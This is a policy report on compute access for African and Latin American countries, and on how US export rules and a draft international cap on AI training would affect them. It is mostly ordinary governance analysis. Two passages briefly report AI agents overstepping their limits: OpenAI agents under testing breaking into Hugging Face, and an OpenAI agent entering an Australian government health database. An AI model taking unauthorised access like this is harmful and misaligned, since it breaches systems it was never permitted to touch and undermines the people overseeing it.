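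This is a good argument against equal shares, but the African and Latin American speakers in Geneva didn't ask for them. Lesotho's deputy minister, who chairs a group of experts for the African Union, said his government had found that the main barrier was data, followed by skills, although most people would name compute. He argued that if countries dealt with those two, demand would grow and compute would follow. That would be a reason to add machines gradually, in places that can already use them.

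The objection is much weaker against a guaranteed minimum. The documented African demand is so small that meeting it would hardly delay anyone else. The chips needn't move either. ICAIN, a network of research institutions, matches teams that need computing with centres that have it. Its director, Katharina Frey, said that members of Data Science Africa didn't have enough compute for their work on weather forecasts for farmers, so the network connected them to Swiss supercomputing centres. ICAIN had no Latin American members in July, and Frey invited universities there to join.

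Civil-society groups want something similar on a larger scale. According to CADE, their statement proposes a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory near Geneva that many countries share. A central hub would coordinate research centres and give innovators and researchers from developing countries access to public computing. This would waste fewer chips than putting a small machine in every capital, but the host government could still cut off other countries' access.

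### Are finished models enough?

El Salvador is the best example for people who think access to AI services can matter more than access to chips. Its vice-president, Félix Ulloa, told the Dialogue that every public school pupil had a free AI tutor from Elon Musk's xAI, and that a telemedicine service built on an AI platform had provided 1.6 million consultations in six months. The government did not have to train a large model first. For a clinic or school in a similar position, a reliable connection and a good foreign model may be worth more than a GPU.

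The government reported these results itself, and they depend on companies continuing to offer the service. A supplier's government can also interfere. In July 2026 Kerry, one of Tanner's co-authors, criticised the Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models, which he thought would damage the administration's hopes of exporting American AI. A downloaded model with published weights is safer from such interference.

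Egypt's delegate argued that an open model doesn't close the gap in a country without the infrastructure or skills to run it, because the obstacle changes from cost to capability. He wanted support for open AI to come with support for using it. Egypt has published its own Arabic language model, Karnak, and has built a legal assistant, a language tutor and healthcare tools on it.

A finished model may also be useless in a smaller language, even if it is excellent in Spanish. A speaker from the UN's forum on indigenous issues cited the scientific panel's finding that only about 1,000 of the world's 7,000 languages have the foundations they need for meaningful inclusion in AI. Adapting a model to a smaller language takes some compute, though for many of these languages the shortage of text is the harder problem. So access to finished models is probably enough for many users, but researchers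 who work on neglected languages also need a modest amount of compute.

### Who would receive the computing time?

A government that gets compute for its country may keep it for its own purposes, which would do little for a student who needs a GPU. It might use it to look for tax fraud, as Mexico plans to do with Coatlicue, or for surveillance, as Huawei's offer to Egypt would allow.

Urvashi Aneja, founder of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, told the Dialogue that developing countries and their funders routinely spend too little on oversight, such as evaluating AI systems and reporting failures. She recommended supporting local research groups, civic organisations and professional bodies, because they outlast governments. Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria said governments can learn what young researchers need by working with groups like the Deep Learning Indaba,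 a large African gathering of AI researchers that he helped found.

Donors could give computing time directly to its users. A global fund could choose projects on scientific merit, as Chile plans to do with its reserved capacity, and publish how many hours went to universities, companies and ministries. Some governments might resist, since the Group of 77 wants member states to stay at the centre of the process, with full respect for national sovereignty. Direct grants would also favour teams that already write good applications, many of them in South Africa, Kenya or Brazil, so the fund might have to reserve some hours for first-time applicants.

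## Which limits on compute would reach these countries?

American export licensing is the limit most likely to reach African and Latin American governments, because Washington decides on licences based on the buyer and the chips' destination. The training thresholds in European and American law are too high to affect most plans in either region. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets a much lower cap, which would stop Brazil's planned supercomputer from running the largest jobs it could handle, and would subject even one new server to inspection.

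### A quota for almost every country

In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department published the first rule to set numerical limits on AI chip exports to African and Latin American countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, but relaxed that requirement for some destinations and buyers.

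The Bureau measures chips by total processing performance (TPP). This is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H100, the type in Petrobras's Harpia, does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800.

The licence requirement started at 4,800. Even the A100, from 2020, is just above that.

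| Destination | Treatment under the 2025 rule | African and Latin American countries |
|---|---|---|
| 18 allies | Mostly no licence, if the buyer certified that it met certain conditions | None |
| Countries under an American arms embargo, and Macau | The Bureau would normally refuse | Cuba, Venezuela, Libya, Sudan and Zimbabwe, among others |
| All others | A national allocation, with exemptions | Brazil, Mexico, Chile, Colombia, Argentina, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Egypt and most of the rest |

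The national allocation was a total of 790 million TPP through 2027, equivalent to 50,000 H100s. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, gives the same number of chips. Every country got the same amount, so Lesotho could have imported as many chips as Brazil. The Bureau could double the allocation for a government that promised to protect the chips in line with American security interests.

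Small orders needed no licence. An exporter that notified the Bureau could sell any one buyer up to 26.9 million TPP, or about 1,700 H100s, in a calendar year. The exporter had to sell directly to the buyer, so a university that bought through a local distributor would not have qualified.

A company could also get "validated" status by passing a security review. This would have allowed it up to about 320,000 H100s in each country by 2027, without using the national allocation. The Bureau based this ceiling on clusters about a year behind those it expected the most advanced models to need.

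Because these limits were set in TPP, they allowed fewer chips with each new generation. Nvidia's B200 does about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 36,000. The national allocation was equivalent to about 22,000 B200s, and the small-order exemption to about 750.

The table compares the allocation with projects in the two regions. The accelerator counts are the earlier estimates, except for Coatlicue's, which is estimated from its likely power use. All are calculated as if every accelerator were an H100.

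| Project | Accelerators | Share of one national allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Chile's national AI centre | 250 | 0.5% |
| Brazil's machine in Macaíba | 2,000 | 4% |
| Mexico's Coatlicue | 5,700 | 11% |
| Kasi Cloud's campus near Lagos, if full | 67,000 | 134% |
| OpenAI and Sur Energy's site in Argentina | 330,000 | 660% |

The public projects would have fitted easily within the quota, but it would have affected the large private campuses, whose owners would have needed validated status. Without that status, Kasi Cloud could have used up Nigeria's whole allocation and still had a quarter of its site empty. That would have left nothing for a national computing centre that wanted more than the small-order exemption allowed.

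The Bureau never enforced the quota. Exporters were supposed to comply from 15 May 2025, but a few days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. In June 2026 the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) noted that no replacement had appeared, and according to Pillsbury, another law firm, the rule was still legally in effect. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the announcement was itself a rule under the law that lets Congress review regulations.

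### The American rule since November 2026

The Bureau formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, when a new rule took effect. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters again need licences for the country groups on the Bureau's earlier lists, which include Egypt. They now also need licences for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because the Bureau thinks buyers there may pass chips on.

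The US restrictions on chip sales to Brazil aim to keep Chinese companies from getting advanced chips to train AI, according to C-Level Folha's *EUA incluem Brasil em lista de países com restrições para comprar chips* (2026). Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio*, points out that the Bureau names no Brazilian company and gives no evidence of a specific case in Brazil. He also stresses that the rule isn't an embargo, since American officials can still approve sales.

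Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Mexico, Chile, Colombia and Argentina are on none of these lists, so an ordinary sale to them needs no licence on account of the destination. The new rule is looser for these countries than the one it replaced, but stricter for Brazil, where the small-order exemption has apparently gone. Morrison Foerster mention only one surviving exception from the Diffusion Rule, for chip manufacturing. Under the 2025 rule, the Brazilian laboratory LNCC could have bought 1,700 H100s without a licence, but it might now need one for a single server.

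The licence requirement also depends on who owns the buyer. An exporter needs no destination licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in the United States, as long as the exporter reports the sale. Microsoft could therefore equip a data centre in São Paulo with Nvidia chips while a Brazilian competitor there waited for a licence. Queiroz sees a risk that Brazilian companies will face greater regulatory obstacles than American-controlled competitors, even if the Brazilian companies benefit from Redata, the federal scheme meant to reduce the cost of building data centres. He adds that this doesn't make Brazilian investments unviable.

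According to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026), the rule covers chips that American companies design, even if other companies make them abroad. The LNCC therefore can't avoid it by using a chip made in Taiwan. Local assembly wouldn't avoid it either, because the licence requirement also covers transfers within Brazil. If a Brazilian factory imported accelerators, built them into servers and delivered them to Macaíba, the delivery could need a licence too.

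In its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security calls the hardware "super intelligence" chips, but it doesn't ask how large a training run the buyer plans. The licence requirement for Brazil applies equally to a chatbot for schools and an attempt to build a superintelligence.

The terms may still change, since the Bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Quantity limits could also return. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes an American proposal under which a project with more than 1,000 chips would probably need government approval before anyone could apply for an export licence. Morrison Foerster doesn't list this proposal among the November changes. If the Bureau adopted it, a machine of about 2,000 accelerators in Mexico or South Africa would need approval.

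### Thresholds in laws and in the draft treaty

The other limits depend on how much computation goes into a model. Those already in law impose duties on developers, while Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs above a set cap.

| Total training compute | Where the threshold appears | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Draft by Scher and colleagues | The developer must report the run in advance, and inspectors monitor it |
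| 10²³ FLOP, for further training of an existing model | The same draft | Prohibited |
| 10²⁴ FLOP, for any training run | The same draft | Prohibited |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | European Union's AI Act | Regulators presume that the model poses a "systemic risk", and its developer must notify them, test it and report serious incidents |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California's and New York's laws on advanced AI | Developers have safety and reporting duties |

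President Biden's executive order of October 2023 also set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Companies had to tell the government about training runs above it, and about any computing cluster able to do 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In the Diffusion Rule, the Bureau used the same threshold to decide which closed models needed a licence before their weights left the United States.

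The European duties apply to a Brazilian developer only if it offers its model in the EU, which could easily happen with a Portuguese-language model because Portugal is an obvious market. The fullest duties under the two state laws apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so they would not apply to a public laboratory in Brazil.

Scher and colleagues call many of their numbers best guesses that need more study. They compare them to the details of nuclear inspections, which were set in separate agreements between the International Atomic Energy Agency and each country, not in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Negotiators could therefore choose a higher or lower cap, but the draft is specific enough to test against a real project.

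### How much could Brazil's machine train?

The tender for the Macaíba machine doesn't include the number of accelerators, so the machine's size has to be estimated from its budget and power supply. The budget of R$959 million was about $166 million at the mid-November 2026 rate of 5.78 reais to the dollar. If each installed accelerator cost $50,000, including its share of servers and networking, that would buy about 3,300.

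The power supply is a tighter limit, since the site's 3 megawatts would run only about 2,000 H100s. B200s need more power, perhaps 2 kilowatts each with cooling, so the site could run about 1,500 of those.

The compute available for training is

chips × operations per second × utilisation × seconds.

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the training run actually uses. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another, and 40% is a reasonable figure for a well-managed run. For 2,000 H100s, at about 10¹⁵ operations a second each, over 90 days (7.8 million seconds), this gives

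2,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The table gives the result for three possible machines. The machine with 4,000 H100s would cost about $200 million and need 6 megawatts, so it would require both a larger budget and a larger site.

| Machine | Compute in 90 days | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 H100s | 6.2 × 10²⁴ | 14 days | 145 days | 4.0 years |
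| 1,500 B200s | 1.05 × 10²⁵ | 9 days | 86 days | 2.3 years |
| 4,000 H100s | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 7 days | 72 days | 2.0 years |

These times assume that the whole machine is used to train one model. At 20% utilisation they would double. Queiroz reports that the government also wants the machine to serve public bodies, universities and companies. A Portuguese model might therefore get only part of it. With a quarter of the machine for 90 days, the model's developers could use between 1.6 × 10²⁴ and 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

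The 10²⁶ threshold is therefore out of reach in practice. Nobody would keep a national supercomputer on one model for two to four years, and by the end its chips would be far behind newer ones. Brazil could reach the European threshold, but only by giving a single model the whole machine for two to five months. Crossing it would mean more tests and paperwork for a model offered in Europe, but it wouldn't prevent Brazil from training the model.

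The cap proposed by Scher and colleagues is a real constraint, since any of these machines would reach it within about two weeks. What Brazil could still train depends on the size of the model. A model with 30 billion weights, trained on 5 trillion tokens, takes

6 × (30 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²³ FLOP,

which is just under the cap. A model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, six times too much. The LNCC could build a mid-sized Portuguese model from scratch and run it for the whole country, provided it reported the training run first and kept the machine in a monitored facility. It could not spend three months on the largest model the machine could train, which is presumably one of the reasons for buying a national machine.

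Brazil would run into the higher thresholds only with a much bigger machine. The Brazilian Report's *Brazil's AI supercomputer tender, decoded* (2026) says the country wants a top-ten AI machine. At the speed assumed for H100s, a machine with 200,000 chips, as many as Colossus had in March 2025, could do 6.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, six times the highest threshold in the table. It would therefore be hard for a country to have a machine near the top of the rankings and be exempt from rules on the most powerful AI.

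Export licensing would matter for an order of any of these sizes. Under the 2025 rule, 2,000 H100s came to 32 million TPP, slightly above the limit for the small-order exemption. The LNCC could have avoided a licence by splitting delivery across two calendar years. For 1,500 B200s, it would have needed either a licence or deliveries spread over three years. Licences were normally valid for one year, but suppliers to Macaíba have up to 520 days to deliver, so the exporter might have had to ask for an extension. Since November 2026, the LNCC has probably needed a licence to buy even a few American chips.

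### Universities and small developers

Most projects in the two regions are far smaller and fall well below the legal thresholds. Adapting the 32-billion-weight model in the earlier example took 5.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a hundredth of the lowest threshold in the draft treaty, so a university could do it ten times without reporting anything.

A university might have to put its computer under inspection. The draft treaty limits clusters outside monitored facilities to the computing power of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 at 2025 prices. A single Nvidia server with eight B200s is as powerful as 18 H100s, so a university that bought one would be over the limit. South Africa's Lengau, with its 36 older V100s, has less AI computing power than five H100s and would be exempt. As chips improve, the limit will cover smaller groups of them unless negotiators raise it.

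For many African universities, the main loss would be their own machine room. They could pool servers in one monitored centre, which might also have better power and staff, but they would need a fast enough connection to use it. The change would be smaller for the national facilities that Nigeria and Kenya want, because a few large sites are easier to inspect than many small ones.

The developers of Latam-GPT would be close to another limit. Their budget could have bought at most about 10²³ FLOP, the level at which the draft would ban further training of an existing model. A worldwide cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would also limit which base models they could use. They started from Llama 3.1, and Meta used more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train the larger versions of that model. Under the cap, Latin American developers could keep adapting existing models, but Meta and DeepSeek couldn't give them a new base model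 trained with that much compute. Better algorithms might make up for some of this.

A cap would also keep the gap from widening in one respect, because American and Chinese companies would have to stop larger training runs too. Neither a developer in Nairobi nor its richer competitors would get the next free model.

### Chip prices

A government can feel a limit through prices even if the rule isn't aimed at it. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes an American tariff of 25%, introduced in January 2026, on certain advanced chips that enter the United States on their way to customers abroad. Suppose the chips for Macaíba took that route and the supplier passed on the full tariff. On 2,000 chips at $40,000 each, the extra cost would be

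2,000 × $40,000 × 0.25 = $20 million,

or 12% of the budget. Shipping straight from Taiwan to Brazil would avoid it, but a buyer that depends on an assembler in the United States may not have that choice. A company such as Cassava, which hopes to buy tens of thousands of GPUs, has more reason than a university to arrange its deliveries around the tariff.

It's harder to predict how a worldwide cap on training would affect prices. The largest developers would need fewer chips for new models, which could leave more for everyone else. But they might use the chips they have to serve more customers, and manufacturers might cut production if they expected lower sales. Memory makers have already sold their output through 2027, so cheaper accelerators would probably take time to reach African buyers.

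Tracking chips could raise costs at the cheaper end of the market. Many African laboratories use old GPUs, and second-hand chips could become a useful source of compute as companies replace their equipment. If sellers had to register every transfer, small sales might not be worth the trouble. An exemption for older chips would mostly solve this, since it takes about eight V100s to match one H100.

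### Access through the cloud

Brazilian researchers can still rent American chips. Because American cloud companies don't need the new destination licence, renting from one of them in São Paulo may become the easiest way to get recent accelerators in Brazil. The Bureau's rule makes Brazil more likely to depend on foreign cloud companies, a dependence the LNCC's machine was supposed to prevent. Brazil could also turn to a Chinese supplier, but that has its own political and licensing risks.

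The November rule does limit cloud access for some customers. Since 2009 the Bureau had held that renting out computing power was not an export, as *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains, so companies in China could lawfully rent chips abroad that they couldn't buy. Now exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s or 330 B200s) to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

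The rule applies worldwide, so it reaches countries that need no licence to buy chips. Few companies in Zimbabwe or Sudan, which are also on the embargo list, will want 330 B200s. The rule mainly affects data centres that hope to rent to large Chinese companies. But small developers in embargoed countries now depend on a threshold that American officials can lower, and cloud providers may turn them away to avoid the paperwork.

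If training runs were capped at 10²⁴ FLOP, a cloud provider such as Amazon would have to refuse any larger job, whether the customer was in Lagos or London. For the cap to work, providers would also have to notice when a customer split one large run among several accounts or companies. Customers might then have to explain what they were training, even for much smaller jobs.

### Foreign customers and foreign-owned sites

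Cassava's site in Cape Town has more than 2,000 GPUs. If they were all H100s, Cassava could use a little over a third of them for Chinese customers before the threshold applied. The Bureau also adds up the computing power of linked data centres, according to Morrison Foerster, so a company with sites in several African countries might not have a separate limit for each one. Data centres that were already above the threshold in November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue.

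Operators must also find out who owns their customers and whether a company that looks independent is training a model for someone in China. Microsoft already has lawyers for this, but a small provider in South Africa may have to hire them and pass the cost on to its customers. If it turns Chinese customers away instead, more GPUs could be available to local developers, but they might pay more because fewer customers would share the cost of the building.

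A worldwide cap could matter most to countries that host computers for others. OpenAI's proposed site in Patagonia would far exceed every cluster limit in the draft treaty, and Argentina would have to let in inspectors even if no Argentine used the site for training. The owner could still run existing models there, but whether that would justify spending $25 billion depends on how much of the site OpenAI planned to use for training. If OpenAI cancelled the project, Argentina would lose the construction work and electricity sales. Chile has a similar risk. Most of its own projects are too small for a training cap to affect, but its scheme to reserve computing power for researchers would provide less if foreign companies built fewer AI data centres there.

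## Would these governments accept, resist or bargain over a limit?

Most African and Latin American governments would probably accept a duty to report very large training runs, object to country-by-country chip quotas, and bargain over rules that subjected their own machines to inspection. This is an inference from their plans and interests, because no government in either region appears to have taken a public position on capping compute. Several have commented on slowing or controlling advanced AI, but they disagree with one another.

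### What governments have said

The AI Diffusion Rule gave these governments a specific limit to object to. TechCentral's *US moves to restrict AI chip sales to much of the world* (2025) reported on the day of the rule's release that it covered South Africa, yet no African or Latin American government seems to have made an official statement about it. Their silence is weak evidence of consent, because a minister's remark to a local newspaper is easy to miss and Washington gave up on enforcing the rule within four months. Jornal de Brasília reported that Lula's government was assessing the impact after the United States added Brazil to its licensing list in November 2026.

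Governments said more at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, where AI came up in 128 of 194 statements, compared with five delegations four years before, according to de Mooij (2026), in *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*. Two months before the Assembly, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had since asked developers to "pace the frontier", and Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis backed the idea without filling in the details. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, recounts that Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI, while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it.

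Presidents Ruto of Kenya and Ramaphosa of South Africa went furthest towards accepting limits. They were the only African leaders among the 22 who signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which Finland and Norway launched. The signatories want companies to let independent evaluators test models before release. They also want UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". A capability threshold depends on what a model can do, such as breaking into computers, not on the compute used to train it. The signatories don't say what the states would do after convening. Kenya and South Africa have therefore endorsed supervision of advanced AI but not a cap, and they don't want supervision to widen the gap in access between countries. No Latin American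 leader signed at the launch, though the list is still open.

Nigeria and Argentina leaned towards resisting a limit. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) quotes Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, as saying, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised not to regulate pre-emptively and to limit the liability of companies that use AI agents. Shettima was defending AI in general, so he might still accept a cap that affected only companies like OpenAI. Milei objects to any government control over innovation, which would include a cap.

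The most direct comment on slowing down came from outside both regions. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, said he took seriously the calls to pace frontier AI, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Many African and Latin American governments could probably endorse that position.

Some prominent people from the two regions support firmer limits. Juan Manuel Santos, a former president of Colombia, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, according to CoinGeek. The call's *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) gave governments until the end of 2026 to agree on limits that AI must not cross. With a few weeks left, no agreement is in sight. Santos also chairs The Elders, a group of former leaders. Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, joined The Elders' appeal for urgent government action on AI, according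 to KBC's *Experts, leaders demand urgent governments action to prevent AI crisis*. Unlike Santos, Thigo currently serves in a government, and his support is consistent with Ruto's signature.

Brazil's senators voted for an AI bill, PL 2338, under which the duties on a system would depend on how much harm its use could cause, according to the Senado Federal. High-risk systems would need records, channels for reporting failures, and procedures for human intervention, including immediate suspension after proven or potentially irreversible harm. The Senate's summary mentions no limit on training compute, but it does mention reducing excessive dependence on suppliers, which such a limit could make harder.

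The bill isn't law yet. In June 2026 Hugo Motta, the president of the Chamber of Deputies, delayed the vote until the two houses could agree (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). In July, Startupi reported that the vote would wait until after the October elections (*Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). On 1 October the bill was still in the Chamber, together with 37 related proposals (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026).

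Senado Notícias also reports that Trump and Xi ruled out regulating AI when they met in late September. Their governments did reach a narrow deal on AI incidents. Scher and colleagues' draft depends on a coalition led by the United States and China, so other governments have had little reason to decide what they think of the draft.

### Four possible responses

These governments might resist a cap because they are already behind. *LLM Harms* (2025), a survey of research on language models, puts Africa's share of the world's AI compute below 1%. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, companies could keep running models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, while a newcomer could train with no more than 10²⁴, a hundredth as much. The rule would be the same for everyone but would preserve the lead of those who arrived early. Algeria's minister expressed a related worry in Geneva, where he described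 a country without computing capacity as dependent. Latecomers may also be suspicious because the leading companies are now asking to slow down.

However, rejecting a cap doesn't give a country any chips, and without a cap the gap would keep growing. A country could try to escape the regime by building its own supply chain. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* predicted that countries under the 2025 quota would do this, and included Brazil among those able to. That is doubtful, since Brazil missed its own two-year deadline for Brazilian accelerators. It would more likely buy from China, but it wouldn't escape the regime that way if China helped to run it.

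A government could also decide that a cap would not affect it. Kenya wants cloud credits for start-ups, Nigeria wants private data centres, and neither has announced a model that would need 10²⁴ FLOP. Officials seldom make this argument in public, perhaps because they gain nothing by saying they don't mind a cap. Lesotho's deputy minister came closest when he prioritised data and skills over compute.

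These governments would be wrong to ignore the talks if the regime looked like the draft treaty, which would affect university servers and the base models that Latam-GPT's developers need. A ministry that stayed away because the training cap was high might find that others had already settled the limit on clusters. The negotiating countries could also overlook these governments. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a workshop paper, assumes that NATO members and China sign an agreement while some states with much less capability stay outside.

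A government has reason to support a limit if it thinks it would bear risks it did nothing to create. A cap would bind the richest firms first, so a country with no such firms would give up little. The risk is already real. According to de Mooij, Australia's prime minister disclosed in September that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database. A ministry in Nairobi or Bogotá with fewer security staff would be at least as exposed. The Elders say AI's harms often fall disproportionately on the most vulnerable.

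There are also economic and environmental reasons to support a limit. *LLM Harms* describes a proposal by competition scholars for "compute quotas", based on the caps that stop one telecommunications company from holding too much radio spectrum. The *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* and the Global South Alliance calls for AI that respects planetary boundaries, which could be a reason to limit the largest data centres. Both proposals could bring allies to a treaty on catastrophic risk, although neither addresses that risk.

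A cap could hurt people who use AI but don't build it. Shettima said AI could transform healthcare, education, agriculture and public administration. If better models would bring cheap medical advice to places with few doctors, a delay could do more harm in rural Nigeria than in Norway. It is unclear how voters would weigh this. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* finds public support for limits plausible in Britain and the United States, but data in most countries is sparse.

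Bargaining means offering restraint in return for access. The prime minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, told the General Assembly that she backed a fund for AI capacity, and linked AI infrastructure to minerals such as cobalt. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, also mentioned minerals when he said Africa must have a stake in shaping the rules. Neither offered to accept limits in exchange.

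Researchers have proposed offering these governments access to compute in return for accepting a limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) is modeled on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, under which states give up nuclear weapons and get access to peaceful nuclear technology. The Center on International Cooperation would pair a framework for evaluating frontier AI with a framework for capacity and access. It doesn't make either conditional on a compute cap, but negotiators could add that condition.

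A country that has no chips to train a model on gains little bargaining power by promising not to train one. Kenya or Chile could instead offer cooperation in a negotiation, such as registering chips, admitting inspectors and turning away developers who want to avoid their home countries' rules.

### What leverage do they have?

The 54 African and 33 Latin American and Caribbean members of the UN hold 87 of the General Assembly's 193 votes, or 45%. That is enough to give an agreement legitimacy or deny it, but Assembly resolutions on AI aren't binding. In the Security Council, which can impose obligations, the two regions hold five of the 15 seats. A resolution needs nine votes, so they would need two more members to block one. The United States and China each have a veto. A coalition treaty outside the UN wouldn't need the two regions' votes.

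They would also have to vote together, which looks unlikely because Milei and Ruto are so far apart. Africa is better placed to coordinate. Spiniello treats the Continental Strategy as an example of how African states can align their positions before the final stages of negotiations, when few choices remain.

Minerals give these governments less leverage than ministers suggest. Congo mines around 70% of the world's cobalt, and its export restrictions in 2025 more than doubled the price. But most cobalt goes into batteries, so battery makers bore most of the cost. Copper matters more to data centres, though it is a small share of what they cost to build. A common estimate is that they need 27 tonnes per megawatt, which costs about $320,000 at $12,000 a tonne. OpenAI's proposed site in Argentina would cost $50 million per megawatt, so even if Chile and Zambia could double the copper price,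 they would add less than 1% to the bill. Refusing to sell would hurt builders more, but it would also hurt Chile, which gets about half its export income from copper.

Governments such as Argentina's and Kenya's can bargain with electricity and land when companies are short of both. Their leverage is limited, though. In Kenya's talks with Microsoft and G42, the companies could wait or build in South Africa. A cap on training would weaken these governments' position further by reducing demand for very large sites. Countries near many users would keep some leverage, because companies would still need somewhere to run finished models.

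The ability to host what others forbid is probably the most powerful card, at least on paper. If Kasi Cloud filled its campus near Lagos with 67,000 H100s, it could do about 2.7 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a second at 40% utilisation. It would reach the proposed cap in

10²⁴ ÷ (2.7 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 37,000 seconds,

or just over ten hours. One such campus outside the agreement could undo it, so the members would have good reason to pay Nigeria to join.

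The difficulty is getting the chips. Every manufacturer of advanced accelerators depends on companies that members of the coalition could control, so sales to Nigeria could stop before the campus was full. The threat is therefore most credible from a country that already has the machines. Hinting at it could also bring export controls sooner, since Brazil's new licence requirement shows that suspicion can be enough to prompt them.

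Rivalry between the United States and China helps these governments bargain while it lasts. *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026) reports that China launched its World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries. If the United States and China jointly enforced a cap, playing one against the other would mostly stop working.

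### Designs meant to win consent

Exempting small users would meet much of the practical demand, because African universities and Kenya's start-ups need only modest machines. Scher and colleagues would already exempt clusters of up to 16 H100s. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s can do 5 × 10²² FLOP in 90 days, a twentieth of the cap. If developers could link 20 such clusters over the internet, they could reach the cap in three months without using a monitored site. Raising the exemption tenfold would let a university keep a useful cluster, but a single cluster could then reach the cap in six months. Negotiators worried about cheating would therefore want a small exemption.

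El Salvador's tutors and clinics depend on models built elsewhere, as would many services in the African Development Bank's AI initiative. A treaty could guarantee access by requiring members to keep selling these models at a fair price. But after the embargo on Anthropic's models, that promise might not reassure anyone, and a poor country would struggle to force a future American president to keep it. A neutral body could hold copies of the weights and release them if a supplier withdrew, though that would create another place to steal them from. Neither measure would satisfy Brazil, which wants to train its own models.

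**A shared international facility.** AUDA-NEPAD's experts wanted African computing centres by 2030, and Brazil's plan includes money to share its machines. Digital Watch's *Smart Regulation Rightsizing Governance for the AI Revolution* (2026) reports that Bella Wilkinson, at an AI summit session in February 2026, suggested that countries with few resources might pool their compute. At Cassava's price of $60,000 per GPU, 5,000 GPUs for such a facility would cost $300 million, a tenth of the fund Guterres asked for. They could supply 43.8 million GPU-hours a year, six times Africa's documented training need.

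The purchase price is therefore manageable, but choosing a site would be harder, since Nigeria and Kenya each want to be the hub and the host could cut off the others' access. The members would also have to agree on the facility's purpose. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) proposes that middle powers pool their data and early training to reach the AI frontier and perhaps pass it. The shared facility is meant to make a cap acceptable to these governments, but a facility built for that purpose would break the cap.

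**A seat in the governing body** would answer the most widely shared demand. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, told the Assembly that AI needs "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". Attendance alone wouldn't be enough. Tanner and colleagues report that France included Kenya, Brazil and Egypt in the AI discussions at its 2026 G7 summit, but as guests they couldn't veto anything. If each state had one vote, the United States and China would probably refuse to hand over control of their chips. Africa would have less than 1% of the votes if they were allocated in proportion to compute.

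The body's powers also matter. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests that it might punish violations by revoking the licences that chips need to keep running, or by having the chips deactivate themselves. Brazil seems unlikely to accept outside control of a shutdown, since it insisted on approving every remote update in the Macaíba tender. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns of verification systems that developing countries "can use but cannot govern". Members would have a real say only if they took part in decisions to switch off machines, and if small members were given the technical staff to judge the evidence.

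Without equal limits on rich states, most governments in either region would have trouble defending a cap at home. They might also want companies to retire existing models that exceed the cap, which the companies would fight hard. Equal limits need inspectors in American and Chinese data centres, and tools that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found aren't ready for a treaty. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

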